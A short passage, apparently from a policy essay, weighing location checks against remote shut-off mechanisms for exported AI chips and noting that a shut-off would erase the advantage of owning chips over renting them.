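Supporters of a shut-off can rightly reply that location checks do little good if nobody can recover a smuggled chip found in Shenzhen or stop it from working. But a shut-off would also take away the main advantage of owning chips over renting them, because Washington could stop a data centre in São Paulo as quickly as it stopped Fable. The hospitals would no longer have years to find another supplier.
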